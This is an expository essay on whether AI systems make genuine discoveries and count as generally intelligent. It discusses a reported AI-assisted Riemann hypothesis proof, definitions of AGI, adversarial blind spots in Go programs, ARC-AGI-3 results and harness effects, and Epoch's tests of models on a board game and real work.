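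The third check matters because a Lean proof can be valid but prove something other than what its title suggests. The fourth guards against a bug in Lean, since programs written separately are unlikely to have the same bug. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound. All the checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered.

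Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors. This is far stronger evidence of correctness than most human proofs get.

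Most of the length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Both prove the same theorems, and six kernels accepted the compact version. Some news reports say that the written proof fills 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge has since said this was a joke.

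### New ideas or familiar ones?

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have already analyzed the October quasi-Riemann proof. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that it uses many things people "had toyed with" but hadn't put together. At first glance, he thought the November proof had "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

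The outline is now fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages:

1. Arithmetic, including the chains of theta lifts, puts a ceiling on certain weighted sums over primes. The ceiling holds throughout ranges such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such ranges as far out as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push one of those sums through the ceiling, so no such zero exists.
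3. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none to the left either.

The last two stages use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the first stage's central ideas, a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if another argument shows that it is smaller, it must be zero. Number theorists have long used arguments of this type, but the objects that Alpöge and Claude applied this one to have a surprising connection to primes.

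People still can't follow the whole first stage in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which also omits the proof of the key arithmetic bound. AI systems wrote much of two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which no person has fully reviewed.

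In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure the proof's breadth with a program that sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between different fields, 29%. Zador concluded that, as far as anyone can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. The figures are only a rough guide, because the program judged each step's field largely from file names, and Zador stresses that he isn't a mathematician.

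In March Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI. On present evidence the second description fits better. By TasteVal's grades, that would make the proof "composed" or "modified", so those labels are a poor guide to importance. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to further zeta functions. Working elsewhere is one sign of a fertile idea, but the extension still assumes three outside theorems, and somebody must check that its code states them correctly.

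The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that this one doesn't. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, made the narrower point to the Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "don't know what the proof is". It is reasonable to demand insight from mathematics as a human pursuit, but whether a solution is correct and new doesn't depend on how soon people understand it. Expositions of the proof are also advancing quickly.

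Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI, and released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages on the same day. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called it credible but said that it takes a completely different approach, so even if it succeeds, it wouldn't be prior art for the method that Alpöge and Claude used. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided whether to award the prize, because it wrote the rules before collaborations between people and AI existed, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

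### The results side by side

The numbers in the last column refer to the five conditions: (1) not supplied, (2) not already known, (3) independently checked, (4) meets the intended task, (5) due to the learned part.

| Result | System | What people supplied | How people checked it | What was new | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon openings, 1990s | TD-Gammon | Rules, some board features, training method | Playing positions out many times | The judgment that a known move was better | 1, 3, 4, 5; 2 in part |
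| Move 37, 2016 | AlphaGo | Rules, human games, search | AlphaGo won the game | A move professionals would rarely consider | 1, 2, 4, 5; 3 in part |
| Satellite antenna, 2006 | Evolutionary search | Simulator, requirements, rules for altering designs | Measurements on real antennas | The shape | 1 to 4 |
| 47 multiplications modulo 2, 2022 | AlphaTensor | The game, training method | Multiplying out the products | The scheme | All five |
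| 48 multiplications for complex matrices, 2025 | AlphaEvolve | A starting search program, the scoring test | Multiplying out the products | The scheme | All five |
| Sorting routines, 2023 | AlphaDev | Instruction set, tests of correctness and speed | Tests, then review for the C++ library | A small saving in instructions | All five |
| Data-centre scheduling rule, 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Simulator, a starting rule | Later workloads, then live use | A better rule for Google's machines | 1, 3, 4, 5; 2 unclear |
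| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | GPT-5 | The list of problems | Bloom recognised published solutions | Nothing except the link to the papers | 3 and 4; fails 2 |
| 380,000 stable crystals, 2023 | GNoME | Known crystals, physics calculations | Calculated energies; some made in laboratories | Disputed | 1 and 5; 2, 3 and 4 in dispute |
| Unit-distance counterexample, May 2026 | OpenAI model | The problem, published mathematics | Mathematicians studied and reused the technique | The arrangements and the technique | All five |
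| Ten proofs, August 2026 | OpenAI model | The choice of problems | Proofs open to outside mathematicians | Answers to ten open problems | All five |
| 3SUM and shortest paths, October 2026 | Anthropic model | The problems, published methods | Two experts simplified and strengthened the proof | Faster methods; two conjectures refuted | All five |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude with Alpöge | The approach, through Alpöge and an OpenAI result | Several independent proof checkers | The proof; probably a new connection between fields | 2 to 5; 1 in part, since Alpöge set the direction |

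## Does finding new solutions make a system generally intelligent?

AlphaZero found chess plans that grandmasters had missed, although each trained copy could play only one game. A system can therefore make discoveries without having general intelligence. Current language models are a harder case. FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automated evaluator, found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known, and language models also draft contracts, repair code and explain recipes. Whether that amounts to general intelligence depends partly on the definition, which researchers dispute.

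### Four definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the system under test, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that receives actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game.
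- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the third and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A system that gets half the reward in all three scores about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much. Even a compact program for chess is far longer than 10 bits, so a trained AlphaZero network's skill at chess would add almost nothing to its score. A language model can attempt any environment that can be put into text, including many of the simple ones,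 and should score much higher.

Nobody can check this, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that this dependence makes the score entirely subjective.

François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, objected to measuring skill at all. Developers can buy almost any level of skill at one task with enough data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The core of his formula, for each task, is

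generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

One measure of intelligence is how well a system copes with situations very different from those it has met, given how much practice and built-in knowledge it had. AlphaZero does badly by this measure. It played 44 million games to learn chess, while a person who played 20 games a day for 20 years would play about 146,000. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read, and that training counts as practice or knowledge too. If the model then masters an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than people need, it looks efficient to anyone who counts only its practice at that game. But people also start the game with abilities they got from evolution and childhood, and there is no agreed way to count those either.

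*Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), grades a system's performance and breadth separately. Its performance levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, to "superhuman", better than everyone. It rates AlphaZero as a superhuman narrow system and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as an emerging general one. To be rated competent, a general system would have to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

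*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human cognition. These include general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, so full marks on the other nine would have brought it only to 90%.

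| Definition | AlphaZero | A current language model |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Almost zero | Much higher, but impossible to calculate |
| Chollet | Low | High on some new games; unclear if training counts as experience |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman but narrow | General, at a disputed level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Close to zero, since it can't read a question | 57% for GPT-5; probably higher now |

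AlphaZero isn't general under any of the four definitions, which disagree only about language models. None of them gives special credit for finding something new. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, so a later model couldn't raise that score by proving the Riemann hypothesis. This is reasonable for a measure of breadth, but it means that a high score doesn't show that a system can make great discoveries, or vice versa.

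### Superhuman play and its blind spots

A narrow system may not even be reliable across the whole of its own task. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

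Amateurs could beat the attacker, so it wasn't a better Go player than KataGo. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't treat the ring as in danger until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

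You might expect a few examples of the ring to cure the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that people built to show the ring attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against fresh attackers | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a transformer | 78% |

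Some of the defences stopped the old attack, but most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular versions of the trap without learning the general idea, which Pelrine learned by watching. Human champions have blind spots too, but they can usually stop falling for one once they are told about it.

Trained agents have similar trouble with altered video games. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. When they moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, the agent's performance collapsed.

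Agents can also do worse when a game is made easier. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Not Even Close to Human Intelligence*, altered Pong so that the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. In the normal game the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position is a good clue to where the ball is. Agents that had come to rely on this clue did much worse in the altered game. People did not have this problem with simplified games.

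These agents could not learn during the tests, which measured whether an old skill carries over to a changed game. Further practice on the new version would probably have restored their scores. But a system that needs retraining whenever a paddle is shifted to a new position has learned something much narrower than how to play Pong.

### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

Language models can at least attempt tasks their developers never planned for. In March 2026, Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how well they do this. Each environment is a small turn-based game with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

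The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(human's actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so if the human needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, the model gets 25%. Squaring the ratio is meant to give blind trial and error almost no credit. At launch, the human reference was the second-best of ten first-time players. That standard is stricter than it sounds. OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, according to MINT Research.

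The best models scored below 1% in March. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the last two figures, though widely compared, come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large like-for-like rise from 7.8% two months earlier.

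ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists newer scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard-harness figures the foundation released in December. The results page doesn't name its harness, but its figures match the provider-adapter scores where both are known.

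| Model | Standard harness | Listed score, or score with provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness changes the ranking as well as the scores, since Fable leads in one column and GPT-6.2 in the other. For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

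A harness can contain the solution, in which case the people who wrote the harness deserve the credit for a high score. Researchers working with Duke University built one by hand for a game they knew, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game. The same approach scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. The provider adapter, by contrast, contains no knowledge of any game. MINT Research reports that Chollet made the same distinction. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This seems right for judging the whole system. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

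On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public for the comparison, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. It reports that brute-force approaches still need far more actions, but that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics.

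Astra's notes suggest how it did so well. It wrote down each game's mechanics as rules, in a compact shorthand it made up as it went along. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a way through, then added rules for combat, and then modelled the patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Its parameters didn't change during any of this, but it was still learning an unfamiliar game, in Chollet's sense, and with less practice than people needed.

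When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation also said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it isn't changing its standard now by declining to call Astra an AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games are short and closed-ended, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

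A small model built for one purpose can also score fairly well on such tests of general reasoning, even if it can't do anything else. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, which uses static visual puzzles. Last year's winning entry on the private version scored 24%. Astra's score is better evidence of generality because the same model also does mathematics, writes software and answers questions about tenancy law.

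### Thirty games and no improvement

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) used Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, to test whether models get better with practice. The part of the game it used takes a person two to four hours.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and played up to 30 games. Epoch told them to take notes, learn from their mistakes and aim for the best possible score in the last fifth of their games. None of them did better at the end than at the beginning. All scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives, though probably above many beginners.

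Enemies and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 consistently tended to rush towards objectives before dealing with threats, so they lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted fewer than eight rounds. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and lasts about 15 rounds, while random play loses 3.5 and lasts about five.

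The models also explored very little. Before each game the player builds a deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are roughly 32 types of deck. With 24 of the 30 games set aside for practice, a sensible player would try many types, but the models played between half and all of their practice games with a single type.

Epoch then gave the models a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21. A later guide with more specific step-by-step instructions helped more, so the models could use good lessons that somebody else supplied. Much of the difficulty was evidently in working out those lessons themselves.

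The expert standard comes from one player's recollections, and Epoch hadn't yet measured how fast ordinary people improve. Its harness was also simple, although quick trials with code execution and commercial coding tools made no clear difference. The most important limitation is that the models tested date from before July 2026, when even GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions. The results therefore don't show that a model can master ARC-AGI-3 and still fail to learn a board game. Finding out would require testing the newer models on the same 30 games.

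### Measured against employees

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of the newest models on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

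Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to notice that they need another draft. The agents that wrote two rejected research papers earlier in the year had similar faults.

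Comparing models with Epoch's employees sets a demanding standard, because Epoch hires specialists. Most adults would fail these tasks too, so the results don't rule out that the models are "competent" in Morris and colleagues' sense. The comparison also covers only one small research institute. It does show that two models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ widely in how well they do actual work, and that neither can yet replace the people who ran the test.

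Ability varies even between neighbouring technical fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

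### Already general, or still missing something?

Some people think AGI has arrived. Semafor reported in the spring that Nvidia's chief executive and the physicist who invented the term had both said so. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the same at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, was more careful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes him as calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

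The case for "general but uneven" rests on breadth. No narrow system could go from number theory to an unfamiliar game to a legal question, and the range keeps growing to include tasks developers didn't directly train for. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it never explicitly trained on. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots.

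Uneven ability also isn't a good reason to deny that a system is general, because people's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at managing a budget, and we don't conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Hardly anyone would meet Epoch's standard for research, reach an expert's score at Earthborne Rangers and prove a new theorem. Requiring a machine to match the best specialist at everything would set a standard that no person has ever met.

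The opposing view judges a system by its ability to keep learning rather than by the breadth of its existing skills. A new employee may be less useful than Fable in her first week, but after six months she has learned which clients exaggerate, which figures in the database are unreliable and what her manager means by "soon". Most language models are frozen between releases, so what they pick up on the job has to fit into notes and conversation history. On this view, GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage matters much more than its one-tenth weight suggests, because that ability would let a system repair its other gaps.

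Models may also look general because their training covers so much. Understanding AI raised the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch similarly read its board-game results as evidence that models remain limited by what they trained on. GPT-5.6's July scores of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 give this some support, since they suggest that little of its skill at one kind of puzzle carried over to the next.

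Part of that gap was due to the harness, however. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old context, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model had seemed unable to learn partly because the harness discarded its earlier reasoning. Any developer can add this kind of memory with ordinary software, so a lack of memory may be easier to fix than an inability to reason.

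Both camps could agree on most of these facts and still use the word "general" differently. Current models are probably general if the word means competent at a wide range of tasks. But there is good reason to hold off on calling them general if it means that a system can enter any job and grow into it, as people do. Whether a system can do this is partly an empirical question, and several observations would help to answer it.

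The most direct test would be to repeat the Earthborne Rangers test with the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3. If their scores climbed steadily over 30 games, with no special training on the game, the claim that language models can't learn from experience would lose its best evidence. Scores that began higher but stayed flat would suggest that developers had added skills but not the ability to acquire them. Long deployments allow a similar comparison. If a model learns from experience and has kept its own notes on a company's accounts for six months, it should make fewer mistakes than a fresh copy, and fewer of the kinds that people had already corrected.

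New tests are informative mainly when they first appear. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. A high score in the first week, from models whose developers had never seen such tasks, would support the view that the models are already general. A score that started near zero and rose sharply after a few months, once developers could practise on the public examples, would be harder to interpret. It would fit equally well with a general learner that had lacked a suitable harness and with a broad collection of skills to which people had just added another. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the old models the new harness and measuring how much of the gain remained.
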